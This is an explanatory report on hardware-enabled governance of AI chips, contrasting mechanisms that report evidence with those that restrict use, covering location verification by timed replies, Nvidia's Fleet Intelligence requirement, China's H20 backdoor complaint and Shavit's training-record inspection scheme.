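# AI chip mechanisms that produce evidence and mechanisms that enforce restrictions

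## What separates a chip that reports from a chip that restricts

An AI accelerator is a processor that specialises in the large matrix multiplications used to train and run AI models. The best-known kind is Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), such as the H100, and a leading developer may link more than 100,000 of them to train a single model. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A few firms in the United States and allied countries control most of the supply. Governments that want some control over AI development have looked to the hardware because chips have to be made and shipped, whereas anyone with access to a dataset or an algorithm can copy it.

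The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but exporters and officials have no reliable way to learn where a chip is or who holds it once it has left the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case of diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to a place or user that export rules forbid. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

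Governments also want to know how much computation goes into a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers report their own totals, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking them.

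Many researchers have proposed building the check into the chip. The proposals have overlapping names, such as "on-chip governance mechanisms" and "hardware-enabled mechanisms". These names cover two quite different kinds of mechanism, those that produce evidence and those that enforce restrictions.

### What the chip does when someone breaks the rule

The two kinds of mechanism differ in what the chip itself does when its owner breaks a rule. An *evidence-producing mechanism*, or reporting mechanism, creates a verifiable record and lets the chip keep running regardless of what the record shows. A *restriction-enforcing mechanism*, or restricting mechanism, itself blocks or slows the chip when a set condition fails.

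A reporting mechanism has an effect only if a person or an institution reads the record and acts on it. For example, an exporter might stop shipping to a customer, or an official might send an inspector. A restricting mechanism works without anyone reading a record at that moment, although someone had to choose the condition beforehand, and in most designs someone holds the key that lifts the block.

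Ordinary computers already come in both kinds. *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux*, an explainer on opensource.com, compares the two. In a measured boot, the machine computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it starts and, without checking them, stores the fingerprints where an outsider can read them later. In a trusted boot, the machine takes the same measurements but also compares each fingerprint with the expected value, and halts the start-up if one doesn't match.

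### The parts that both classes share

The *root of trust* is the secret key and minimal circuitry inside a chip on which all its signed statements depend. Nvidia fuses the keys into the H100 GPU at manufacture. *Firmware* is the low-level software that runs the chip, which the chip's maker can sign and update. *Secure boot* checks the maker's signature on the firmware at start-up, and the chip does not start if the check fails.

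*Attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or state, which a remote party can check. A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the hardware's owner. An attestation about a workload is more trustworthy if its measurements come from inside such an environment, where the owner cannot easily edit them.

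Nvidia already sells chips with an on-chip root of trust and attested boot. It added both with Hopper, the H100's generation, and sells the combination as Confidential Computing, which is meant to keep cloud operators from reading their customers' data. Governance reverses this arrangement, because the party a regulator distrusts is often the one with the chip in its own building.

### How a chip signs a challenge

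The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has issued a general description of attestation. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, divide the work among an *attester* (here the chip), a *verifier* that checks the chip's statement, and a *relying party* that decides what to do with the result. Put together with the boot process above, a typical exchange runs like this:

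1. At the factory, the chip receives or generates a private key $sk$, which never leaves it. The maker vouches for the matching public key $pk$.
2. At start-up, the chip measures its software layer by layer. It hashes each layer $L_i$ (a hash $H$ is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes) and folds the result into the running total: $m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(L_i))$. The final value $m$ depends on every layer and on their order.
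3. The verifier sends a *nonce* $n$, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the nonce together, $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m \,\|\, n)$, and returns all three values.
5. The verifier checks that $\sigma$ is valid under $pk$, that the maker vouches for $pk$ and has not revoked it, that $n$ is the number it sent, and that $m$ matches a known good value.
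6. The verifier passes its finding to the relying party, which acts on it or does not.

The nonce prevents the owner from recording a good answer once and replaying it forever. But as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a matching nonce proves only that the chip signed after the verifier asked. The values inside the statement may be much older, and the signer is responsible for making sure they are still current.

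The match in step 5 also has a limit, because it shows that the software is what the verifier expected but not whether that software is any good. The whole scheme depends on keeping $sk$ secret. Anyone who extracts it can sign anything they like on any machine, and the signatures will still verify.

### Turning the statement into a restriction

None of those six steps stops a chip. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank's system that will not transact with a machine unless attestation shows the machine is in a good state. A rejected machine cannot complete the transaction, but it keeps running. In another of their examples, a watchdog timer in a protected part of a device forces a reboot if fresh attestation results do not arrive at regular intervals. Here the relying party is inside the device, and the device's own operation depends on those results.

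An AI chip can work the same way with one more message. The chip sends out its signed statement, the verifier checks it, and the verifier then signs a short permission and sends that back. Now the chip does the checking, with a public key that the maker has stored in memory nobody can alter. Without a valid permission the chip slows down or stops. (An operating licence, a signed and expiring permission that a chip must hold to run at full speed, is the best-known version.)

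Location verification illustrates the difference. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. O'Gara and colleagues write that an outside authority could then work out the chip's location and act according to its policy, or the chip could respond directly, for instance by restricting its own operation in an area under export controls. Ansari cites a proposal by Brass and Aarne for "region locking", which disables a chip whose location nobody can verify.

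If the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case had carried a reporting mechanism, their replies would have slowed or stopped once they left the data centre, and a regulator could have treated that as a warning. Someone would still have had to notice, ask the company for an explanation and act on the answer, while the chips were running in China. A region lock would have made them useless there, or at least much slower, as long as the lock worked.

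A region lock can disrupt legitimate users in ways that a reporting mechanism does not. If a network fault delays a reply from a legal data centre, a reporting mechanism leads to a query to the operator, but a region lock could halt a training run. Some developers also want to disconnect their data centres from the internet entirely to protect their models from theft. A chip in such a building cannot answer a remote server, so a reporting mechanism would show a gap in the record, while a lock would shut down an honest customer unless the design let the chip prove its location another way.

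### Cases near the line

Secure boot is itself a restriction. O'Gara and colleagues call it an extreme form of throttling, since a chip won't start if its firmware fails authentication. Nearly every reporting mechanism relies on secure boot, so one could argue that no chip purely reports. The two classes make sense only relative to a governance rule about where the chip is, who has it or what it computes. Under a rule about location, a chip counts as a reporting chip if it reports where it is and keeps running anywhere, even if it won't boot on forged firmware.

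Nvidia's confidential mode can block workloads, but it is not a restriction for governance purposes. When the mode is on, the GPU accepts no workloads until someone sets it to a "Ready" state. According to Nvidia's documentation, this does not happen automatically after attestation, and the user or the managing software has to give the command. The technology magazine ACM Queue describes a control bit that a software tool uses to switch the whole mode on or off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a firmer condition on the newer Blackwell generation, where the GPU releases the keys for an encrypted session only after the attestation chain validates. A failed check therefore does withhold the keys, but this protects customers who asked for the protection and does not hold anyone to a regulator's rule.

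Automating the response outside the chip does not change whether a mechanism reports or restricts. A cloud company's software might read attestation reports and suspend an account within seconds, with no human involved. The chip would still run for the next customer, so the mechanism only reports. If the software instead withheld a permission that the chip needs in order to compute, the mechanism would restrict.

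Chips with updatable firmware are the hardest to classify. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes that firmware updates could add early versions of an operating licence to exported AI chips. If that is right, a chip that now only reports could later restrict use without any change to the silicon, and its class depends partly on which firmware the maker signs. A buyer who wants assurance that a chip will *only* report has to trust the maker's future updates as well as the current design.

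### Tamper-evident and tamper-resistant

Because the owner may be the attacker, both classes need protection against someone with a laboratory and plenty of time. *Tamper-evident* hardware lets the interference happen but leaves a trace that an inspector can find. *Tamper-resistant* hardware makes the interference hard, or destroys the function that the attacker was after. (O'Gara and colleagues give that second property its own name, "tamper-respondent", and use "tamper-resistant" only for measures that price out some attackers but not all.)

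Even a destructive response to tampering can fall in either class. If opening the case erases the key that signs reports, the chip can still compute but can no longer produce evidence. If it erases a key that the GPU needs to boot, the chip can no longer run at all.

Tamper evidence is easier to build than tamper resistance, but it is useful only where inspectors can get in. CNAS suggests it as the next step after the early firmware licences, sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible, with stronger protection to follow in later chip generations. Ansari goes further and argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard for hardware governance in general, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check declared nuclear material. That seems sound for a treaty between states that admit each other's inspectors, but it helps much less with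 smuggled chips. If a chip is in a building that no inspector will ever enter, its region lock has to withstand the attack, because nobody will be there to see a broken seal.

### How other authors divide the field

CNAS draws nearly the same distinction as this report, between "verification" and "operating licenses", and O'Gara and colleagues separate mechanisms for visibility from mechanisms for enforcement. Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms into three groups by purpose: monitoring detects what people use computing power for, verification proves claims of compliance, and enforcement constrains or penalises violations. Sorting the twenty by what the chip does gives different groups from counting monitoring and verification as reporting and enforcement as restricting. Some mechanisms appear twice in this sorting because they have more than one version.

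| Ansari's group | The chip reports | The chip restricts | The work happens outside the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Operation counts; location checks | Caps that halt the chip at a set count | Cloud billing records; workload classification; customer identity checks; power metering; chip registries and trade data |
| Verification | Workload attestation; training records; signed claims from an added processor | Licences that stop the chip on expiry; training runs that need several parties' signatures | On-site inspection |
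| Enforcement | None | Limits on links between chips; off-switches; remote slowdown or shutdown; compute licences enforced in hardware | Suspension of cloud accounts; export controls; legal licensing and registration; controls on chipmaking equipment |

Ansari's grouping suits a different question, which is what a regulator is trying to achieve. For that purpose, it matters little whether a chip or a customs officer does the work. *Beyond Training* (2026) later applies the same three groups to running finished models. Its enforcement group includes a rule that keeps a model's operation within a given jurisdiction, which relies on location attestation from the hardware. If the service running the model is what refuses to run it elsewhere, the chip is only reporting its location.

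The labels can also mislead in the other direction. Ansari's entry on counting operations, which is listed under monitoring, includes a proposed cap that automatically halts execution once the count reaches a threshold. A legislator who relied on the label "monitoring" could therefore vote for a chip that also enforces a limit.

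## Location reports from Nvidia chips and the dispute over hidden controls

Location verification is the reporting mechanism closest to wide use. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that can show which country its data-centre GPUs are in, and in November 2026 it told some cloud companies outside the United States that they would have to install it. The GPUs keep running whatever the software reports. But China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that one of its chips could both track its user and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claims. The dispute is an early test of whether people outside the United States will believe that a chip that reports its location does not also restrict its use.

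### How a timed reply limits distance

Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out a way to locate AI chips by timing their responses. Most earlier timing schemes came from cloud storage, where customers wanted to check that a provider kept their data in the country it had promised. GPS would be far more precise, but its signals often don't reach inside data centres, and one research team built equipment to fake them for about $200.

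*Delay-based location verification* measures the round-trip time of the signed challenge described earlier. A server at a known place (a *landmark*) records the time $t_0$ when it sends the nonce and the time $t_1$ when the chip's signed reply arrives. If the signature is valid, the landmark uses the round-trip time, $T = t_1 - t_0$, to calculate the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

Both times can come from the landmark's clock, so the verifier does not have to trust a clock in the owner's building. Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could answer for the chip.

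Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond, which is roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel out and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

$$d_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 200 \times T = 100\,T \quad \text{(km, with } T \text{ in milliseconds)}$$

Suppose an owner has declared that a chip is in Singapore, and there is a landmark in Singapore too. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a signal through fibre needs at least 26 ms to get there and back. If the chip replies in 8 ms, it is within 800 km of the landmark and cannot be in Hong Kong. Any reply in under 26 ms rules Hong Kong out. (Hainan island is nearer, a little under 2,000 km from Singapore, so ruling that out as well takes a reply within about 19 ms.)

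The figure of 100 km per millisecond assumes the signal travels through fibre. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at close to 300,000 km a second, which raises the figure to 150 km per millisecond and lowers the Hong Kong threshold to about 17 ms. A reply that takes 20 ms therefore rules out Hong Kong only if nobody has built such a link. Brass and Aarne think building one would take a great deal of effort and might not work, because switching the signal from fibre to radio and back takes time.

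A verifier could avoid the problem by always using the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, but more chips that are where they are claimed to be would then fail the test. After some experiments with real network timings, IAPS expected that nearby chips would often reply too slowly to pass, perhaps more than half the time.

### A quick reply proves more than a slow one

Timing can show that a chip is near a landmark server but not that it is far away, because an owner can delay a reply, by holding it back or sending it by an indirect route, but can't shorten the time the signal needs to cover the distance. A landmark in Shanghai therefore can't prove that a chip is outside Shanghai. A chip near the server could wait 50 ms before answering and look as if it might be 5,000 km away. The verifier has to put the landmark close to where the chip should be and require a quick reply.

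Ordinary networks add plenty of delay even when no one is cheating. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. Internet traffic often takes long detours because its routes follow commercial agreements between network operators.

Brass and Aarne work through two cases using real timings and a landmark in Osaka. From a data centre in Tokyo, the one-way time is 4.665 ms. That puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, so it is almost certainly not in China. From a data centre in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka includes both Tokyo and Shanghai. The chip could therefore be in China, but the slow reply doesn't prove that it is, so someone has to investigate.

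The test therefore has two results, "ruled out" and "unresolved". It can give "ruled out" only where a landmark is closer to the chip than any forbidden territory is. This is easy in South America and hard in Gdansk, which is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A chip in Gdansk would have to reply within 1 ms, including the time to compute the signature. IAPS expects a few landmarks to be enough for each region far from China and Russia, while parts of East Asia, Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe may need one for each major city.

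Much of the argument over whether owners can fool location checks conflates estimating where a machine is with testing whether a chip is within a set distance of a landmark. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, relays critics' view that a state like China could beat the checks with proxies, virtual private networks (VPNs) or artificial delays. These tricks work against systems that estimate location. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. But they make a chip more likely to fail the distance test, because they lengthen the signal's round trip and the test rejects round trips that take too long.

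IAPS worries more about *dark fibre*, private cable that an attacker can lease to avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. It estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Such a line would fool a system calibrated to ordinary internet delays. But the 100 km rule is already based on a straight cable with no congestion, so dark fibre can remove the safety margin that slow networks normally provide but cannot make a chip look closer than it is.

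A stolen key is a more serious threat to the narrow test, because the timing locates whatever machine holds the key. If someone extracts the private key from a GPU in Shanghai, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer for it, and the landmark will record a fast, valid reply. Tee and Happel raise this objection in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* and propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of by a key. In small-scale tests, they re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but those tests don't show how well the method would work with hundreds of thousands of chips from the same production line.

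### What the checks would cost

Brass and Aarne estimate that checking whether chips are outside restricted countries would require several dozen landmarks at most and probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The estimate is low because the design needs no new hardware on the chip. Nvidia's chips already have the necessary security processors, so a firmware update would probably be enough.

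They estimate that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but they call these figures extremely tentative. At those rates, forty servers would cost between $380,000 and $1.16 million over four years. The headline number is therefore plausible for the machines, but it leaves little for the staff who would have to follow up every unresolved reply.

Later estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS figure of 100 to 500 servers near the world's major data centres, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This may still be too high, because the landmark servers could be rented, as they were in a demonstration on H100 chips that used servers Google rents to anyone. Even the top of the range is small next to the cost of designing one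 leading-edge AI GPU, which CSIS puts at $500 million or more.

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways of checking a chip's location. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review, CSET concluded that having chips send a signal was the cheapest option. Infobae lists the alternatives as inspections of the buildings and sworn statements from the companies. It reports CSET's ranking but not the costs behind it, so the IAPS estimates are more useful for checking the calculations.

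The ranking is easy to believe for inspections. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site visits as effective but labour-intensive, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has few staff for the number of chips in circulation. Sworn statements presumably cost very little to collect, but smugglers will sign false ones.

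Inspectors can also be fooled or bribed. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* describes a case in which smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors "dummy servers" and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers. A dummy server has no key with which to sign a challenge, so a location check would have exposed it. But an inspector can talk to the staff and see who runs the site, which timing measurements cannot reveal.

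### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

Nvidia's version began as a tool for customers. In December 2025 the Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported that the company had built a location feature, had shown it privately and planned to offer it as an optional software update. An Nvidia official said the feature used the confidential-computing functions of the newest GPUs and estimated a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. In its own statement, Nvidia described customer-installed software for monitoring the "health, integrity and inventory" of a fleet of GPUs and did not mention smuggling. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but, according to Infobae, did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

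Nvidia made the product, called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how it works. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers to collect telemetry (running measurements from the hardware) and send it to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. The program has read-only access, so it can take readings from the GPU but not change what the GPU does. In the terms introduced earlier, the GPU is the attester, Nvidia's service is the verifier, and the relying party is the customer or, in an audit, BIS.

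Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of Nvidia chips: Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. But according to TecnoAndroid, only Blackwell and Vera Rubin get the cryptographic attestation that confirms a component is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. A report from a Hopper chip such as the H100 therefore seems to depend on software running on a server that the owner controls. That is fine for a customer tracking its own equipment, but it is much weaker evidence when the customer wants to deceive a regulator. The H100 is among the chips that smugglers have sold in China.

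Two steps in November 2026 changed who has to use Nvidia's location tool. Early that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. The tool was still voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

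Nvidia then announced a broader rule on 30 November, the day before its chief executive was due to face questions in Congress about how advanced chips had reached China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing ("neoclouds") must use Fleet Intelligence to show which chips they have and where, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

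In its announcement, Nvidia gave no start date and, as TecnoAndroid points out, did not explain how auditors would establish a chip's location. They might rely on signed and timed replies, or simply on the address the software reports. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for providers that fail to comply.

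Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes a CNAS estimate that smugglers moved about 100,000 controlled GPUs into China in one year, with a range of tens of thousands to a million. The two groups of chips probably overlap little, because most of the covered GPUs presumably belong to customers who installed the software while it was optional, and smugglers had no reason to install it.

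### What changes when the report is compulsory

The new requirement does not make Fleet Intelligence a restricting mechanism, because a GPU whose owner refuses to install the software still computes as fast as before. Any penalty from Nvidia would fall on the owner's business, for example through a lost partnership or a refused order.

A penalty of that kind deters companies that want to keep buying. A neocloud has to order each new generation of chips to stay competitive, so losing its place in the queue is a serious threat. The penalty doesn't deter a shell company that places one order and then disappears. Erich Grunewald, an IAPS researcher, told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through such companies, in Malaysia or another third country. The Malaysian case with the 2,400 chips followed the same pattern. Unlike a supply condition, a region lock would still restrict those chips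 after the company had disappeared.

Once a contract requires customers to run the reporting software, a missing report is a breach, and Nvidia or BIS has a reason to ask questions. While the software was optional, a missing report carried no information, because most customers had never installed it. Reports can still be missing for innocent reasons. CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that some data centres have no outside connection. A workable rule would have to state how long a chip may go without reporting and what its owner must show instead, perhaps by letting an inspector see the chip.

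Nvidia also has a conflict of interest in reading the reports, because it sells the chips, runs the service that checks them and decides whether to cut off a paying customer. The same conflict already affects its inspections, which, according to GZERO Media, are often done by local salespeople at Nvidia and at Super Micro, a company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. Software removes salespeople from the measurement, but Nvidia still has an interest in the sale. The audits by BIS are meant to provide an outside check, and their usefulness will depend heavily on whether BIS can see the raw replies or only Nvidia's summary of them.

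Even an honest and accurate location report doesn't show who is using the chip. *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites an S&P Global report that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A chip in Johor could pass every location check while a company in China uses it over the internet. The Commerce Department addressed this separately in mid-November 2026, with rules that require overseas data centres serving customers in certain countries to identify the end users. Nvidia says it will apply those rules worldwide. The rules depend on knowing the customer, and Fleet Intelligence shows only that the chip has not moved.

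### China's complaint about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market. In July 2025, a few weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on selling it there, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks". According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had any backdoor. Transformer reports that it also stated publicly that its chips contain no kill switches and that building them in would be a bad idea.

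The timing helps explain the suspicion. Two months before the summons, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. In the same month as the summons, the White House published an AI plan that called for exploring location verification on advanced chips. In the American press, experts from both governments were discussing trackers and off-switches for the same products, often in the same article. Trade publications also discuss the two together. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* introduces its subject as methods that show where a chip has gone and can "even restrict where it is being used".

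Transformer points out that timing a chip's reply needs neither a kill switch nor an encrypted backdoor, but the Cyberspace Administration raised tracking and remote shutdown in the same complaint.

The regulator's position has some technical basis. A buyer can confirm that a chip responds to a location challenge, but it is far harder to confirm that no command could stop the chip, because that means searching all of its circuitry and firmware. Nvidia's denial also covers only what the H20 does now, and a later firmware update, perhaps one ordered by the US government, could change that.

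China also had reasons to complain that had little to do with engineering. It wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and CSIS argues that Beijing has used earlier US controls to justify heavy investment in domestic chipmakers. A public complaint about backdoors helps with that goal whether or not the H20 has one. The episode is therefore decent evidence of how a rival government will respond to talk of location features, but weaker evidence of what it believes about them.

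It is also weak evidence of the buyers' views. GZERO Media reports that Chinese universities and research institutes kept acquiring restricted Nvidia chips through 2025 and 2026, well after the summons. They evidently wanted the performance more than they feared a hidden switch. But they could use the chips without installing Fleet Intelligence, so their purchases don't show that they would accept a mandatory tracker.

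The customers outside China who own the 100,000 covered GPUs are the best evidence that some buyers accept a reporting feature, but they installed the software themselves, could read its source code, and got a useful maintenance tool in return. Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* grants that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would make Washington appear to be extending its control over American AI technology. If that is right, buyers care at least as much about who ordered the feature and who sees the data as about whether the chip can stop itself. Nvidia's November 2026 requirement falls between a voluntary feature and a government mandate, since a private company imposed it, under pressure from Congress, to supply evidence for government audits.

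### The security objection to a mandate

Some security specialists object to compulsory location features even for buyers who have nothing to hide. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, makes the case in three parts. The first is that a new mechanism gives attackers a new target. The US government, its military and its allies use the same chips, so a flaw in the mechanism could reveal where their most sensitive computers are. A flaw in older chips might remain for as long as anyone uses them.

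The second concern is that location checks will lead to kill switches. The Senate version of the Chip Security Act would have officials study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If manufacturers then built such a feature, an attacker who took control of it could shut down hospitals or power stations that depend on the chips.

The third part of the case is the history of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while giving the government a way in. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in that access mechanism in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

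Supporters of the bill reply that a location check is much more limited than any of this. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that operators already monitor every GPU's power consumption and temperature, which can reveal more about their work than a rough location does. It adds that the location data would go to companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSIS, which is sceptical of the bill overall, confirms that the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that would weaken cybersecurity.

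The supporters have the better argument on the Clipper comparison. The Clipper chip contained a secret that let an outsider read the user's messages. In a timed challenge, the chip signs a random number with a key that already exists for other purposes, and the verifier learns the chip's identity and its maximum possible distance from the landmark. This doesn't let anyone read the data or send the chip commands.

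The fear of a slide towards kill switches is harder to dismiss, because some of the bill's supporters want to go further. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor, plans to propose next year that every advanced processor be required to verify a licence before it can connect. That would be a restricting mechanism, and the danger of an attacker shutting down hospitals would then be real. That danger is a good argument against Foster's next proposal, or at least for designing it very carefully, but a weaker one against timing replies, which could go ahead alongside a legal ban on restricting mechanisms. Buyers abroad would still have to trust Congress not to repeal the ban.

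Supporters sometimes promise more precision than the method can provide. The CAIS Action Fund describes verifying that a chip stays within a 50-mile (about 80 km) radius. To pass that check, the chip would have to sign and return its reply within 0.8 ms, to a landmark in roughly the same city. IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to between 10 km and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the landmarks. Country-level checks are realistic across most of the world, but a 50-mile check would need far more landmarks than the low-cost version of the scheme includes.

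The remaining security objection mostly concerns the records. A single timed reply reveals very little, but a service that collects the identity and location of every enrolled GPU holds a record of where much of the world's AI computing capacity is, including sites that owners would prefer to keep private. An attacker who broke into the service could obtain that record without tampering with any chip. The operator could reduce this risk by recording only whether each chip passed the check for its declared country and deleting the timings. But an auditor could not then verify the results, so the operator would have to keep some of the evidence for at least as long as an audit might take.

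## Training records that inspectors check afterwards

A location report shows where a chip is but not what it computes. A chip that never leaves its declared data centre can still train a model that breaks a rule. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips keep records from which an inspector could later work out what they had trained. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

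In its basic form, Shavit's proposal is a reporting mechanism. It covers rules on large training runs, whether a government sets them for its own companies or rival states agree on them. A rule might cap the total computation, ban certain training data, or require approval for models that score above some level on a test. Shavit assumes that a chip owner may want to break the rules, but only if it can still appear to comply.

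### Proof-of-learning

Shavit builds on *proof-of-learning*, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Its original purpose, according to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), was to let people prove that they own a model, or check that a contractor did the training they paid for. A thief who copies a finished model gets its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, but not the history that produced them.

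Training changes the weights in many small steps, each using a batch of data. In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves a checkpoint of all the weights every $k$ steps ($W_0, W_k, W_{2k}, \dots$), along with the data used in between and the training settings. A verifier picks some of these segments and runs them again. Starting from $W_i$, it repeats the $k$ steps, gets its own result $W'_{i+k}$, and accepts the segment if

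$$\|W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k}\|_2 < \varepsilon .$$

The verifier allows a tolerance $\varepsilon$ because hardware noise makes two runs of the same training diverge slightly. It replays only a few segments because that takes far less compute than the original training.

### From the chip's memory to the inspector

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the weights, called a *shard*. Shavit's scheme uses the shards to tie the owner's account of a training run to the chips that did the work:

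1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its shard $\omega$ to storage that the owner controls. It keeps a hash, $h = H(\omega)$, in memory that only the firmware can write to. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
2. The owner keeps a *training transcript* for each run, made up of the settings, the data in order and the checkpoints. It gives the verifier only hashes of these, which commit it to one version of events without revealing the contents.
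3. An inspector picks chips at random from a register, checks their serial numbers, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The inspector can visit the data centre, or the owner can send the chips to a neutral site.
4. The owner loads the shards and transcripts onto a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, replays some segments and checks that the result comes close to $\omega$.
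5. The cluster then tests the transcript against the rule, for instance by adding up the computation, and reports only whether the owner passed.

The owner has to keep the shard itself, not just its hash, because replay is only approximate and nearly identical shards have completely different hashes. The owner also has to keep transcripts of small runs, since a shard alone doesn't show how large a run it came from. Each checkpoint may take up terabytes, so storage is a significant expense.

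Shavit also describes a version in which the chip sends its signed hash to a server and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges it. That version can restrict as well as report, because whoever runs the server can stop the chip by withholding the acknowledgement. Keeping the hashes on the chip avoids this and also works in a data centre with no internet connection.

### How many chips to inspect

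The inspector needs to find only one chip from a hidden run. If a fraction $f$ of the owner's chips took part, a random pick misses them with probability $1-f$, and $n$ picks all miss with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n .$$

With $f = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this gives $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$. The total number of chips doesn't matter, so 300 inspections work as well for a million chips as for 30,000, provided the hidden run used 1% of them. But if the run used only 0.1% of the chips, 300 inspections would find one of those chips about 26% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 inspections.

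Shavit's own formula also accounts for chips that took part but happened not to save a snapshot. If a chip saves $\lambda$ snapshots a day on average, the chance that it saves at least one in $t$ days is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. At one snapshot every ten days, the chance is 95% over a month, and the 300 inspections in the example would succeed about 94% of the time.

From this, Shavit calculates how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, if the run lasts a year:

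| Limit on a training run (operations) | Inspections a year, 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ (the size of GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ (about the EU's threshold) | 771 | 77,200 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | 60 | 6,020 |

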